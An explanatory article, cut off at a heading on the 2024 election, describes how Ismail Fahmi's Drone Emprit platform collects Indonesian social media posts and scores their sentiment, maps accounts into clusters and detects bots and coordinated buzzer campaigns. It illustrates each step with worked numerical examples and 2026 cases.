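# Drone Emprit: how Ismail Fahmi's platform maps Indonesian social media conversations

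## What Drone Emprit is and how it collects posts and scores sentiment

Drone Emprit is an Indonesian system for monitoring and analysing social media and online news. It collects posts on a chosen topic, counts them, labels their sentiment and emotion, and maps which accounts interact with each other. Its creator, Ismail Fahmi, is an information scientist with a doctorate from the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. He lectures at Universitas Islam Indonesia and founded Media Kernels Indonesia, the company that owns the software.

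According to Inside Indonesia's *Beating the buzzers*, Fahmi launched Drone Emprit after organised "cyber troops" attacked Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, then governor of Jakarta, ahead of the city's 2017 election. Indonesians call the people who do this work buzzers. They promote a message online, often for pay and often through several fake accounts each. Tempo's *Drone Emprit Founder Dissects Problems Surrounding 'Buzzers'* (2021) reports that Fahmi told a seminar in September 2021 that buzzing had become a profession.

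Fahmi's software now supports three services. Media Kernels Indonesia sells monitoring to clients. Fahmi publishes analyses of current controversies on X, formerly Twitter, under the name Drone Emprit, with the stated mission to "educate the public with data". He and Universitas Islam Indonesia also offer Drone Emprit Academic, a free version limited to Twitter, where researchers, students and journalists run their own queries. Most of the detailed public explanation of how the system works comes from Fahmi's teaching in 2019 and 2020, and much of it is about the Academic version. It may not apply to the analyses that reached the news in 2026, which cover six social platforms as well as online news.

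### From a research question to a set of posts

In a lecture in November 2020, Fahmi took students through the collection of data in this order:

1. The analyst writes down a research question.
2. The analyst turns the question into keywords and sends them to Twitter's streaming interface, a connection that delivered new tweets containing those words as users posted them.
3. Drone Emprit stores the tweets, and the analyst applies filters to the stored data, for example to remove posts that use a keyword in another sense.
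4. The posts that remain form what Fahmi called the "population". Every later count, chart and percentage describes this set and nothing else.

In *Pemanfaatan Aplikasi Drone Emprit Academic dalam Menganalisis Opini Publik di Media Sosial*, a study from the following month, Arianto (2020) used the platform's Academic version to examine how Twitter users talked about an Islamic bank for Muhammadiyah, a large Muslim organisation. Arianto entered the keywords "Bank" and "Muhammadiyah", set a date range, examined the map of accounts, and sorted the conversation by retweets, mentions and hashtags. The Academic version also estimated users' ages and regions and the share of bots.

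An analyst can remove a filter and rerun the analysis, but tweets that matched no keyword were never collected. In 2020, Twitter's free search could recover tweets from the previous seven days. For older tweets, Fahmi quoted a price of 100 US dollars per 50,000, or 2,000 dollars for a million. An analyst who started ten days after a scandal broke therefore had to buy the tweets from the first three days or do without them.

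This makes it tempting to start with very broad keywords, and the cost of doing so is noise. The wiretapping case that filled Indonesian news in November 2026 makes a good example, because it concerns the alleged bugging of President Prabowo Subianto and has drawn in a former national police chief named Listyo Sigit Prabowo. The keyword "Prabowo" matches both men. Suppose 10,000 posts about the case exist, and compare two queries, with invented numbers:

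- "Prabowo" AND "penyadapan" (wiretapping) returns 4,000 posts, of which 3,800 are about the case. The set is 95% clean, but 6,200 relevant posts are missing, including any that say "bugged" in slang or refer to the president only by his office.
- "Prabowo" OR "penyadapan" returns 60,000 posts, of which 9,500 are about the case. Only 500 relevant posts are missing, but 84% of the set is about something else.

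Precision is the share of collected posts that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant posts that were collected. An analyst can estimate precision by reading a few hundred collected posts chosen at random. Recall is much harder to check because the collection doesn't include the relevant posts that the search missed.

For the real analysis of this case, Nafian (2026), in *Warganet Beri Sentimen Negatif soal Kasus Penyadapan ke Makar*, lists keywords including Polri (the national police), Kapolri (its chief), the names of three people, penyadapan (wiretapping), makar (treason), Geng Solo, Istana (the palace) and Presiden. If these were joined by OR, "Presiden" alone would bring in posts about any president. The analysis covered 629,206 social media posts over 27 days, or about 23,300 a day across six platforms. That looks too few for such a broad search, so a tighter combination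 of keywords or later filtering probably reduced the set. Individual keywords can also skew the result. "Geng Solo", the Solo gang, is an unflattering name for the circle around former president Joko Widodo, and the people who use it are presumably not representative of everyone with a view on the case.

Some of Drone Emprit's queries have been broader still. In Tempo's *Drone Emprit* (2020), the keywords for comparing public trust in the government's handling of Covid-19 and of a contested jobs law were "government", "Indonesia", "mayor", "regency", "province" and an abbreviation for provincial government. Such broad terms are useful because they catch many complaints that never name the law or the disease, but they also catch irrelevant posts, such as traffic notices and posts about football. The results therefore depend almost entirely on the filters, and an outsider can't reconstruct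 them from the keywords alone.

### Data access since 2023

The free stream at the centre of Fahmi's lecture ended in 2023. On 2 February, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its data interface a week later (Hendrix, 2023, *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*). Academic access lasted until 29 April, according to researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute. The new prices ranged from 100 to 42,000 US dollars a month, according to VOI's *Twitter Researchers Charge IDR 630 Million Per Month For Access To Decahose*. The top price was for universities that wanted the Decahose, a live stream of about a tenth of all tweets.

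Prices affect the choice of keywords as well as the budget. A scientist who studies talk about e-cigarettes said in Fortune (2023) that the usual method was to add every brand name and synonym that came to mind, and that a charge per word would "force me to rethink how wide a net I cast". Indonesian topics involve regional languages, abbreviations and nicknames, and a shorter keyword list would keep the standard spellings but miss posts written in slang.

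There appears to be no documentation of how Drone Emprit has collected posts from X since then, or of how it collects them from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Threads, all of which its 2026 analyses include. A monitoring company can pay the platforms for data, buy it from a reseller, or run software that reads public pages, and each method misses different material. It is also unclear what Drone Emprit counts as a "mention" on a video platform, which could be a title, a caption, a comment or a transcript of speech. Drone Emprit Academic depended on the access that Twitter withdrew, so a writer citing a recent study that used it should check for a statement of where the tweets came from.

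Until Fahmi or the company explains this publicly, a rise in counted posts between, say, 2022 and 2026 could reflect more conversation, more platforms or a different supplier. Comparisons within one analysis are safer if access did not change partway through.

### How the system labels sentiment and emotion

Once the set of posts is fixed, software labels each post positive, negative or neutral. In a workshop on Drone Emprit Academic, Fahmi taught that several models do the labelling. A sentiment model is usually trained on posts that people have already labelled. It then uses the words and word combinations associated with each label to assign the most likely one to new posts. Several models can give the same post different labels, which helps identify posts that are hard to classify, but the published percentages don't show these differences.

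Emotion scoring in the workshop worked differently, using a word list. Each word on the list is linked to one or more emotions, so a word for "betray" might count towards anger and a word for "threat" towards fear. The program looks up each word in a post and counts the matches for each emotion. Ikhsan (2022), in a thesis at Universitas Riau, scored Indonesian tweets this way with the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a widely used list, though not Drone Emprit's own. Looking up words one at a time makes the result easy to trace but ignores context. "I am not angry" counts towards anger unless the program has a rule for negation, and in informal Indonesian the word for "not" may appear as *tidak*, *nggak*, *gak* or *ga*. A misspelt or abbreviated word that is missing from the list scores nothing.

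Sarcasm is harder because it can use the vocabulary of praise, as in a post that reads "our law enforcement is truly magnificent" under a report of a botched investigation. Nahrowi (2026), in *Analisis Pengaruh Emotikon untuk Deteksi Sarkasme pada Komentar Bahasa Indonesia Menggunakan Indobert–BiLSTM*, tested a classifier on Reddit and Twitter comments that language experts had labelled as sarcastic or not. The classifier combined IndoBERT, a language model trained on Indonesian text, with a second network that reads the sequence of words in both directions. It labelled 95.39% of the comments correctly, but accuracy fell to 76.79% when Nahrowi removed the emoticons.

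A drop of almost 19 points means that the model relied heavily on the emoticons and rather less on the sentences. Many text-processing systems delete emoticons before scoring, and would therefore lose their most useful evidence. On comments that did contain emoticons, accuracy was slightly higher, at 96.46%, but the macro F1 score, which gives sarcastic and sincere comments equal weight regardless of their numbers, fell from 0.939 to 0.898. The model evidently did worse on whichever kind was rarer.

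None of these figures carries over to Drone Emprit, whose models and cleaning steps may be quite different. Fahmi does not appear to have published an accuracy figure for the system's sentiment labels, or explained whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, took over the scoring in 2025 or 2026. Such models handle irony and slang better than a word list can, but their accuracy still needs to be tested. This takes little work: people label a random sample of posts from a given analysis, and the analyst reports how often the software's labels matched theirs.

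### Two controversies of 2026

In October 2026 Indonesia's Constitutional Court declared a petition concerning Gibran Rakabuming Raka, then vice-president, inadmissible. The lawyer Denny Indrayana and 11 others had filed it. *Drone Emprit Ungkap Respons Publik Usai Putusan MK Soal Gibran* (Fadhliansyah, 2026) reports Drone Emprit's analysis of the conversation on X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Threads and online news from 10 September to 6 October. The system counted 93,411 items, compared with 113 in a period before the filing. The daily count peaked at 9,325 on 6 October, the day of the ruling. On X alone it peaked three days earlier, partly because of a clip of a judge questioning an education ministry official about school documents.

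Of these items, 51.1% were positive, 25.8% neutral and 23.1% negative. A sentiment percentage means little unless the reader knows its target, which here was the lawsuit against Vice-President Gibran. A post demanding that the court hear the case counted as positive, so the positive majority was bad news for him. The dominant emotion was anger, according to the article's summary box, which IDN Times produced with AI assistance and had its editors review. That is consistent with the positive majority because people furious about the documents supported the petition.

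Sentiment also varied by platform, with 65% of items on X positive towards the lawsuit and Instagram more evenly divided. The overall figure therefore depends on how much of the material came from X. If X supplied half of it, the other sources must have averaged about 37% positive. If X had supplied only 30%, with opinion on every platform unchanged, the overall figure would have been about 45.5%, less than a majority. This is one reason the undocumented collection methods matter even to someone interested only in sentiment.

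Ariesta (2026), in *Sentimen Negatif Kasus Penyadapan Prabowo Capai 33,5 Persen*, covered the wiretapping case for 3–10 November. Nafian's analysis covered 4–30 November, by which time the case had grown to include an accusation of treason. The 33.5% in Ariesta's headline appears to be the negative share of social media posts and news articles combined. Among the posts alone, 35.8% were negative, while 89.9% of the news coverage was neutral.

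| Analysis | Period in 2026 | Items counted | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibran ruling (Fadhliansyah) | 10 September–6 October | 93,411 posts and news items | 51.1% | 25.8% | 23.1% |
| Wiretapping (Ariesta) | 3–10 November | 322,184 posts | 15.5% | 48.7% (by subtraction) | 35.8% |
| Wiretapping and treason (Nafian) | 4–30 November | 629,206 posts | 45.8% | 6.9% | 47.3% |

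The two November analyses can't be read as a trend in opinion, although the neutral share was about 49% in the first and 7% in the second. Ariesta's analysis of 3–10 November found roughly 157,000 neutral posts. The analysis of 4–30 November found only about 43,000, even though it covered all but one of the same days and almost three more weeks. A later shift in opinion could not have made the earlier neutral posts partisan, and the posts of 3 November are unlikely to account for the difference, since the conversation on X peaked on the 4th. The query, the target of the sentiment or the scoring must therefore have changed between the two analyses. A changed target is perhaps the most likely explanation, because the later analysis set out to find who was promoting and who was criticising the treason accusation, but the published numbers fit the other explanations too.

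### How small labelling errors reverse a narrow lead

In the analysis of 4–30 November, the software classified 47.3% of the 629,206 posts as negative and 45.8% as positive, a gap of 1.5 points, or about 9,400 posts. The main risk is that the software misclassified posts, which collecting more posts would not fix. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since the margin of error would be only about 0.1 points if the posts were a random sample.

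Suppose that the true shares were 47.5% positive and 45.6% negative, with neutral posts labelled perfectly. Suppose also that the software mislabels 5% of positive posts as negative and 2% of negative posts as positive. Then:

- measured positive = 47.5 − (0.05 × 47.5) + (0.02 × 45.6) ≈ 46.0%
- measured negative = 45.6 − (0.02 × 45.6) + (0.05 × 47.5) ≈ 47.1%

The order flips, and the result is very close to the published one, even though the imagined classifier labels almost 97% of all posts correctly. This happens because it mislabels posts more often in one direction than the other. If it had mislabelled 3.5% in each direction, the errors would nearly have cancelled out and positive posts would have stayed ahead.

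Errors are likely in both directions here. Sarcastic praise of the police would inflate the positive count, so correcting it would widen the negative lead. But a post such as "arrest the traitors, jail them all" supports the prosecution in hostile words, and a model that relies more on vocabulary than on the target would label it negative. Only a hand-labelled sample could show which effect was larger. These numbers are good evidence for Nafian's description of opinion as split, but not for the statement that negative sentiment was slightly dominant. The 28-point gap between positive and negative in the Gibran analysis is large enough that only very bad labelling could reverse it.

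### Why shares of posts are not shares of people

Drone Emprit's percentages are shares of posts, so even if every sentiment label were correct, they would not measure shares of people. One person can write any number of posts, whereas an opinion poll selects people at random and counts each of them once. But many users of the tool write as though its "population" of posts were a population of citizens, and Arianto concluded that Drone Emprit Academic can be used to analyse current public opinion.

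The share of posts that support a view can differ widely from the share of people who hold it. If 30 of 100 people support a lawsuit and write ten posts each, and the other 70 oppose it and write two each, supporters write 300 of the 440 posts, or 68%. This can happen without deceit, because people on one side of a controversy are often more enthusiastic than those on the other. Buzzers with several accounts each and software that posts automatically add to the distortion.

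The data also leaves out people who have no account on the monitored platforms, who read but never post, or who discuss politics only in private WhatsApp groups. Engagement figures do not account for them. The Gibran analysis recorded 355.68 million reactions, more than the number of people in Indonesia, so many users must have reacted repeatedly. The 51.1% measures the balance of material that someone scrolling through the topic might have seen in those weeks. This is useful, particularly to a politician or newsroom following an argument as it develops, but estimating how many Indonesians backed the petition would require a survey.

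## How accounts are mapped into groups

Drone Emprit collects the text of each post and records who responded to whom. It uses these records to draw a map in which each account is a point and each interaction between two accounts is a link. Researchers call this method social network analysis, or SNA.

On Twitter, a retweet links the person who shared a post to its author. A reply links the two people in the exchange, and an @-mention links the writer to every account named in the post. People who post an opinion that nobody answers or retweets may have no links. Those without links count towards the sentiment percentages but play no part in the grouping.

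### Retweets as a sign of agreement

Fahmi taught students to read a retweet as a sign of agreement and an @-mention as a sign of discussion. By this rule, a map of retweets should separate the camps in a controversy, and a map of @-mentions should bring together people who argue with each other.

The rule is more reliable for patterns of many retweets than for single ones. In *Democracy in the Indonesian Digital Public Sphere*, Sumartias, Pulubuhu and colleagues (2023) used Drone Emprit to collect 691,250 tweets from May to October 2021 about a "nationalism knowledge" test at Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission, which dismissed dozens of employees who had failed it. One of the most popular tweets, with 2,317 retweets, reported that the commission had suspended Novel Baswedan and 74 colleagues. People who retweeted it were passing on news that many of them presumably disliked. If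 both camps retweet the same news account, it joins them on the map even though they agree on very little. Ironic retweets cause a similar error, as when critics share a minister's clumsy statement to mock it.

Quote posts are a bigger problem because they let users attach comments, often hostile ones, to other people's posts. Software that counts a quote as a retweet would record an attack as agreement. Danaditya (2021), in *Using Network Analysis on Twitter Data to Identify Threats*, studied a protest against a decree on alcohol investment and combined @-mentions, quotes and retweets in one network of accounts. Such a network shows who interacts with whom, but Fahmi's rule can't be applied to it. There appears to be no public statement of how Drone Emprit treats quotes.

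An @-mention does not always mean discussion. In a 2021 analysis for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, Sastramidjaja and Rasidi describe a pro-government buzzer who tagged an environmental activist and urged followers to attack him. Comments calling for the activist to be shot soon filled his posts. On a map of @-mentions and replies, this attack would look like a lively exchange.

### Measures of an account's position

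A small invented network illustrates the usual measures. It has two groups of four accounts. Every account has interacted with every other account in its group, which makes six links per group. One more link joins Ani in the first group to Budi in the second, for a total of 13.

- **Degree** is the number of other accounts to which an account has a link. On a retweet map, analysts often count only incoming links, to find the accounts that most people retweet.
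- **Betweenness** is the number of pairs of other accounts whose shortest route along the links passes through the account. Analysts use it to find accounts that connect parts of the map.
- **PageRank**, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, gives more weight to links from accounts that themselves rank highly. Imagine a reader who moves from account to account along random links and, 15% of the time, jumps to any account at random. An account's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends there. It helps to find accounts that other prominent accounts retweet.

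| Measure | Ani and Budi (each) | The other six accounts (each) |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 4 | 3 |
| Betweenness | 12 pairs | 0 pairs |
| PageRank | 15.0% | 11.7% |

Ani and Budi differ only slightly from the others in degree and PageRank, but their betweenness is clearly higher. Ani lies on the shortest route between each of the three other accounts in her group and each of the four accounts in Budi's, which makes 12 pairs.

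Sumartias and colleagues treated betweenness as a measure of influence and found the highest value for the account of Febri Diansyah, the commission's former spokesman. But an account can have high betweenness on a retweet map without connecting opposing camps. If ten people retweet one account and never interact with each other, that account lies on the route between all 45 pairs of them. Diansyah's account was probably such a hub, since the study also concluded that activists could not bridge the two camps.

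The same study ranked accounts by "impact" (followers multiplied by engagements). The news site Detik came first with 17.1 million followers and only 422 engagements, while Diansyah's account drew 46,208 engagements. Readers therefore can't interpret a list of top accounts well unless they know which measure produced it.

### Splitting the map into clusters

A cluster is a group of accounts that interact more with each other than with the rest of the map. The standard measure of how well a network splits into such groups is modularity:

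Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of links in the whole network. For each group, L is the number of links inside it and d is the sum of its accounts' degrees. The Σ adds up the results for all groups. L/m is the share of links inside the group, and (d/2m)² is roughly the share that would fall there if every account kept its degree but linked at random.

In the example, m is 13, and each group has L = 6 and d = 13. Modularity is therefore 2 × [6/13 − (13/26)²], or about 0.42. Putting all eight accounts in one group gives 0, and moving Ani into Budi's group gives about 0.22, so the original split is better than either.

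Real maps have too many possible splits to test them all. The Louvain algorithm, a popular shortcut, starts with every account in its own group and moves accounts one at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises modularity most. It then treats each group as a single point and repeats until no move raises modularity. The order in which it visits accounts can affect the result, so accounts near a border between groups may change groups from one run to the next.

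Danaditya used Louvain to group hashtags that appeared together, rather than accounts. Sumartias and colleagues mapped their Drone Emprit data in Gephi, a free network program, but didn't name a grouping method. Fahmi does not appear to have published the grouping or layout method that Drone Emprit itself uses, so outsiders can't tell whether its clusters come from modularity, another algorithm or an analyst's visual judgment.

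Fahmi has said that the groups Drone Emprit calls "clusters" are properly called "components". In network theory, a component is a part of a network with no links to the other parts. Ani's and Budi's groups are two clusters but one component, because a single link joins them. Without that link, they would be two components, and modularity would rise to 0.5.

Fahmi's correction therefore fits only maps where the camps have no contact at all. Large political controversies seldom produce such maps, so "cluster" is usually the better word. Sumartias and colleagues, for instance, found that links between supporters and critics of the anti-corruption test were rare, but even one link would make the two camps a single component. The distinction also affects how far a reader can trust the groups, because any correct program will find the same components in the same data, while clusters depend on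 the method and its settings.

### How analysts name the groups

The software finds the groups, but an analyst has to name them, using labels such as "government supporters", "opposition", "activists" or "K-pop fans". To choose a name, the analyst usually lists the most retweeted accounts in the group, reads their profiles and posts, and checks which hashtags they use. Two analysts could reasonably choose different names, particularly for a group that contains both opposition politicians and activists who distrust them.

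Sentiment labels are a poor substitute for this reading. In the anti-corruption study, 40.12% of tweets counted as positive, but this doesn't show that a large camp favoured the test. Sumartias and colleagues reprinted the ten most retweeted "positive" tweets, and none defends the test. One expresses dismay at a report that female employees had to say whether they would remove their headscarves.

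Hashtags are better evidence of a group's position, but their totals can be a misleading measure of its size. The study lists four hashtags that supported the test, used a total of 38,931 times, and five that supported the dismissed employees, used 32,651 times. The test's supporters were ahead by that count, but the most retweeted accounts included Diansyah's and those of several employees who had failed the test. A group can lead the hashtag count by repeating its slogans often, even if few people retweet its members.

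Profile pictures are even weaker evidence. A picture of a Korean singer identifies a fan, and fans may disagree about politics or have no interest in the topic. Danaditya found a general tweet about lowering one's expectations that carried the alcohol protest's hashtags alongside tags for the Korean band BTS. A hashtag search would count its author as part of the protest.

### The Omnibus Law maps of October 2020

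On 5 October 2020, Indonesia's parliament passed the Job Creation Law, widely known as the Omnibus Law because it amended 73 laws at once, according to Inside Indonesia's *The role of cyber troops in promoting Indonesia’s controversial pro-business bill*. The government said the law would encourage investment and create jobs, while labour unions, students and environmental groups said it would weaken workers' rights and forest protection.

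Sastramidjaja and Rasidi write that Fahmi's map of Twitter hashtags from 28 September to 5 October already showed overwhelming rejection of the law. *Analisis Drone Emprit* (Bahtiar, Hanafi and colleagues, 2023) summarises an interview in which Fahmi described the sequence of events. Students and activists tried to build a trend on 4 October, with little success. Public anger grew the next day, when the law passed, and the hashtags climbed much further once K-pop fans joined in. Judging by their profiles, most of the accounts belonged to people aged 18 or under.

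Fahmi also mapped the evening of 5 October separately and found only one big cluster, which opposed the law and contained academics, student executive bodies, non-governmental organisations, activists and K-pop fans. *K-Pop fans rise as powerful force to bring criticisms against jobs law* (Oktavianti, 2020) gives the period as 5 to 8 p.m., while the version that Bahtiar and colleagues reprinted runs until 10 p.m. Accounts with K-pop pictures dominated among the top influencers, and Fahmi described most participants as non-partisan.

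Fahmi first suggested that fans who didn't know much about the law had joined the hashtag campaign and learned about the law that way. A day later he corrected this and said most of them did know about it. A map of links and profile pictures can't settle the question, because it contains no information about what people knew.

By 16 October, the map showed messages both for and against the law instead of a single cluster. Accounts differ on the balance between them. Sastramidjaja and Rasidi write that hashtags promoting the law dominated social media by mid-October. They attribute the change to pro-government buzzers and to hostile news coverage, which intensified after people set fire to Jakarta bus stops during a protest on 8 October. But a caption in *Beating the buzzers*, an article Sastramidjaja wrote alone for Inside Indonesia, describes the same map as evidence of significant opposition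 before pro-law messages took over.

Both descriptions could be right if the law's supporters led in hashtags while its opponents still had a large cluster of accounts, much as in the anti-corruption case a year later. The takeover may also have come a few days later than the first description implies. Either way, the shift toward the law's supporters was clear by November. VOI's *The Decreasing Trend Of Rejection Of The Job Creation Law* (2020) reports Fahmi's finding that conversation about the law had declined since 8 October and that the government's case dominated the hashtags. Fahmi thought the opponents' efforts were too sporadic and used too few infographics, memes and videos.

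The supporters' share of posts would also rise if opponents posted less, so none of this shows that Indonesians changed their minds. Opponents had several reasons to post less, including fatigue, online abuse and the prosecutions that Sastramidjaja and Rasidi describe. The shape of a cluster also doesn't reveal whether software ran some of the accounts.

The early maps are no better as a guide to public opinion. *Most Indonesians who are aware of job creation bill support it* (Ghaliya, 2020) reports a July 2020 survey of 2,215 people, of whom only 26% knew about the bill. Of those, 52% wanted parliament to pass it and 37% did not. So about 14% of everyone surveyed knew about the bill and supported it, while about 10% knew about it and opposed it. According to the same Jakarta Post story, support was stronger among rural, poorer and older people with less education, who were presumably much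 less likely than students and K-pop fans to be on Twitter.

The survey predates the maps by almost three months, and opinion may have shifted in the meantime. But in a telephone poll from 25 September to 5 October, reported by the news site Sumutkota, still only 31.2% were aware of the law, so most Indonesians had apparently not heard of it. Fahmi's map, which covered almost exactly the same days, is good evidence that the people tweeting about the law overwhelmingly rejected it, and that its supporters had no comparable presence on Twitter when it passed.

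### Distance, silence and other platforms

The distance between two clusters on a map depends partly on the layout program, though readers naturally take it as a sign of political distance. Many such programs treat links as springs, make all points repel each other, and let the positions settle. A different starting position or a stronger repulsion can move the clusters even when the links stay the same. Whether a cluster appears on the left or right has no meaning, and neither does the distance between two groups with no link between them. The number of links between groups is safer evidence of how close they are politically.

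The absence of silent users also weakens claims about what people see. Sumartias and colleagues concluded from their two clusters that an echo chamber had formed and that users' own decisions, not Twitter's algorithm, had created it. Retweets can't establish either point, because someone may read both sides every day and retweet only one, and the data doesn't show which posts Twitter displayed.

Drone Emprit's 2026 analyses extend well beyond X, but there appears to be no public explanation of how, or whether, the system links accounts on the other five platforms. Threads has a close equivalent of the retweet. On TikTok and Instagram, however, people often share videos by private message, which leaves no public link, and YouTube interactions are largely comments, which may be friendly or hostile.

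An analyst could instead link accounts that comment on the same videos or use the same hashtags, but those links would show a shared interest in a topic, so Fahmi's rule about agreement would no longer apply. Anyone citing a recent map therefore needs to know which platforms it covers and what its links represent.

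## How bots and coordinated amplification are detected

Accounts that constantly retweet each other may be bots, a paid team or a few enthusiastic friends, and these can look the same on a retweet map. To tell them apart, analysts have to establish whether software runs the accounts, whether they follow a common plan, and who, if anyone, pays for them.

An account can be automated, coordinated with others or paid, and knowing whether one of these is true tells a researcher little about the other two. A program that posts earthquake alerts is automated but has no part in a campaign. Twenty students in a WhatsApp group who agree to post the same hashtag at 7 p.m. are coordinated, but they post by hand and without pay. A celebrity may be paid for a single tweet and write it personally. Arguments about buzzers often confuse the three, and so do some studies that use Drone Emprit.

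### The Botometer test

Fahmi's teaching material from 2019 and 2020 describes how Drone Emprit Academic tested for bots. It sent an account's profile and about 200 of its tweets to Botometer, a classifier developed at Indiana University. Botometer used them to calculate some 1,200 numerical features, covering such things as the account's age, followers, posting hours and vocabulary. The classifier was trained on accounts already labelled as bots or humans, and it returned a score for how closely the new account resembled the known bots. Drone Emprit Academic used this score to classify the account as a human, a cyborg (part person, part software) or a robot.

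The cyborg class is the hardest to interpret. An account may get a medium score because a person and a scheduling program both use it, or because the evidence about an ordinary user is mixed. High and low scores can also be misleading. Someone who retweets a hundred posts a day and never writes their own may look like a bot, while a program that posts rarely and varies its wording may pass as human.

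Botometer is also harder to apply to Indonesian accounts because some of its features measured English vocabulary and sentiment, which mean little for tweets in Indonesian. Its makers therefore also offered a score that left those features out, but it is unclear which score Drone Emprit used. Even the language-independent score relied on posting habits, and what is normal in one country may be unusual in another. For example, a classifier trained on few accounts like theirs could easily mistake Indonesian K-pop fans who share the same video all evening for bots. There appears to be no published test of Botometer on a labelled sample of Indonesian accounts, so its error rates for them are unknown.

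### Why most flagged accounts may be human

Those error rates matter because humans usually far outnumber bots. Suppose 10,000 accounts discuss a topic, 5% of them (500) are bots, and a test catches 80% of bots but wrongly flags 10% of humans. The test would flag 400 bots and 950 humans, or 1,350 accounts. Only about 30% of the flagged accounts would be bots, and an analyst who reported the raw result would put the share of bots at 13.5% instead of 5%.

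The same test gives very different results when bots are rarer or more common:

| True share of bots | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 700 | 77% |

An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total:

true share = (flagged share − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10)

If the test catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of humans, a flagged share of 13.5% means that 5% of the accounts are bots. But the correction doesn't show which of the 1,350 flagged accounts are bots, so it doesn't help identify them.

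A stricter threshold would make naming accounts safer. If the test caught half the bots and wrongly flagged 1% of humans, it would flag 250 bots and 95 humans. Almost three-quarters of the flagged accounts would then be bots, but the test would miss the other 250 bots.

Averages hide a different problem. Nuzila (2023), in *Analisis Drone Emprit Kenaikan Harga BBM 2022*, studied the Twitter conversation about Indonesia's 2022 fuel price rise and reported an average bot score of 1.55. Nuzila adds that the smaller the score, the fewer accounts look like bots. This sounds reassuring if the score used Botometer's usual scale of 0 to 5, but very different groups can have that average:

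- If 100 accounts all score 1.55, none of them looks much like a bot.
- If 75 accounts score 0.4 and 25 score 5, the average is also 1.55, but a quarter of the accounts have the highest possible score.

A third group, in which every account scored 2, would have a higher average but no obvious bots. The number of accounts above a stated threshold would be more informative, ideally with the number of posts they wrote, because a few very active bots can produce much of a conversation.

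### Botometer since 2023

Botometer used to fetch an account's data from Twitter whenever someone requested a score, so it depended on the access that Twitter restricted in 2023. Its makers, the Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) at Indiana University, announced a replacement called Botometer X. According to a June 2024 note in the software's documentation, *botometer*, Botometer X is an archive of scores based on data from before June 2023. Users can also supply an account's data to get a new score, according to Indiana University's catalogue entry *Botometer Pro Api*.

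The archive has no scores for accounts opened after that date. Its scores for older accounts reflect past behaviour, so if a campaign bought a dormant account in 2025, the account would still have its previous owner's score. Calculating new scores avoids both problems, but the analyst must first obtain the tweets. Botometer was also built for Twitter and doesn't work on the five other social platforms that Drone Emprit now covers.

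Fahmi does not appear to have explained publicly what Drone Emprit uses instead of Botometer, the documented method for 2019 and 2020. A writer who finds a bot percentage in a newer analysis should therefore ask how the company calculated it.

### Signs of coordination

Many buzzers are people, so even a perfect bot test would miss much of their work. Finding coordination requires comparing accounts. OSoMe, which developed Botometer, treats this as a separate task and lists another program for it in *Open Source*. Analysts usually look for repeated text, bursts of posts, new or anonymous accounts, and dense groups of mutual retweets.

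Exact copies of a text are easy to find. To find near-copies, a program can break each post into overlapping three-word sequences, then divide the number of sequences two posts share by the total number of distinct sequences across the two. For example, "The new law creates jobs for young people" has six sequences and "The new law creates jobs for our young people" has seven. They share four of nine distinct sequences, so their similarity is 4/9, or 0.44. That is high for two posts by strangers, unless both are quoting the same headline, slogan or petition.

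McRae and colleagues (2022), in *A pro-government disinformation campaign on Indonesian Papua*, used duplicate posts to identify a Twitter campaign about the region, where an independence movement has long fought Indonesian rule. The campaign didn't flood hashtags or try to make its accounts look influential, so studying only trending topics and top influencers would probably have missed it. This is a good reason to search for repeated text even when a conversation looks quiet.

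AI-written posts make searches for repeated wording less effective. A language model can express the same message in hundreds of ways, so two posts from one campaign may share no three-word sequence. Software that compares meanings can still group them, but it will also group posts by people who independently hold the same opinion.

Timing can help reveal coordination when the wording varies. If two people each share a story at a random time on the same day, they have about a 1 in 720 chance of posting within a minute of each other. But people don't post at random times, since a football goal, a court ruling or a push notification from a news app can prompt thousands of posts within a minute. Accounts that post together on many unrelated topics are therefore more suspicious than accounts that did so once.

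Accounts that all opened in the same week, with no photographs and few followers, also deserve a closer look. But people join platforms during a crisis, and critics of the government have good reasons to hide their names. Baharudin and Tehusijarana (2026), in *What the mass purge of Indonesia-linked YouTube channels says*, report that Indonesian social media users had recently described home visits, warnings and pressure to delete political posts. Treating anonymity as a sign of a buzzer would cast suspicion on some of these people.

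Combining signs makes the evidence stronger, but not as strong as it would be if the signs were independent. If three signs were independent and each appeared in 5% of innocent groups, all three would appear together in only 1 innocent group in 8,000. But fans who organise a campaign will often copy a slogan, post it at an agreed time and retweet each other, so one innocent cause produces all three signs.

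### How #MahasiswaPelajarAnarkis spread

People and software can amplify a hashtag together, as Fahmi found when he traced #MahasiswaPelajarAnarkis, which described university students and school pupils as anarchic during the student protests of September 2019. He found that anonymous accounts and giveaway accounts, which offer prizes to people who share a post, started the hashtag. Accounts that behaved like bots then amplified it, and ordinary users took over once it had become prominent.

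A single bot percentage for the whole hashtag would hide this sequence. Suppose bot-like accounts wrote 300 of the first 500 posts, and ordinary users then wrote another 20,000. The bot-like accounts would have written 60% of the opening posts but only 1.5% of the total. Hourly counts would reveal their role, provided the collection included the earliest posts.

The giveaway accounts belong to real users who share a hashtag to win a prize. A bot test should not flag them, but their posts are poor evidence of what they think about student protests. The last stage is also ambiguous, since users who condemn a hashtag often repeat it, which raises its count.

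The order of events makes it plausible that the early accounts caused the hashtag's later popularity, but doesn't prove it. The protests were already a major news story, and many Indonesians might have argued about the students' conduct under another hashtag. The early accounts' most likely contribution was the hashtag's wording.

### Dense groups in the 2024 election

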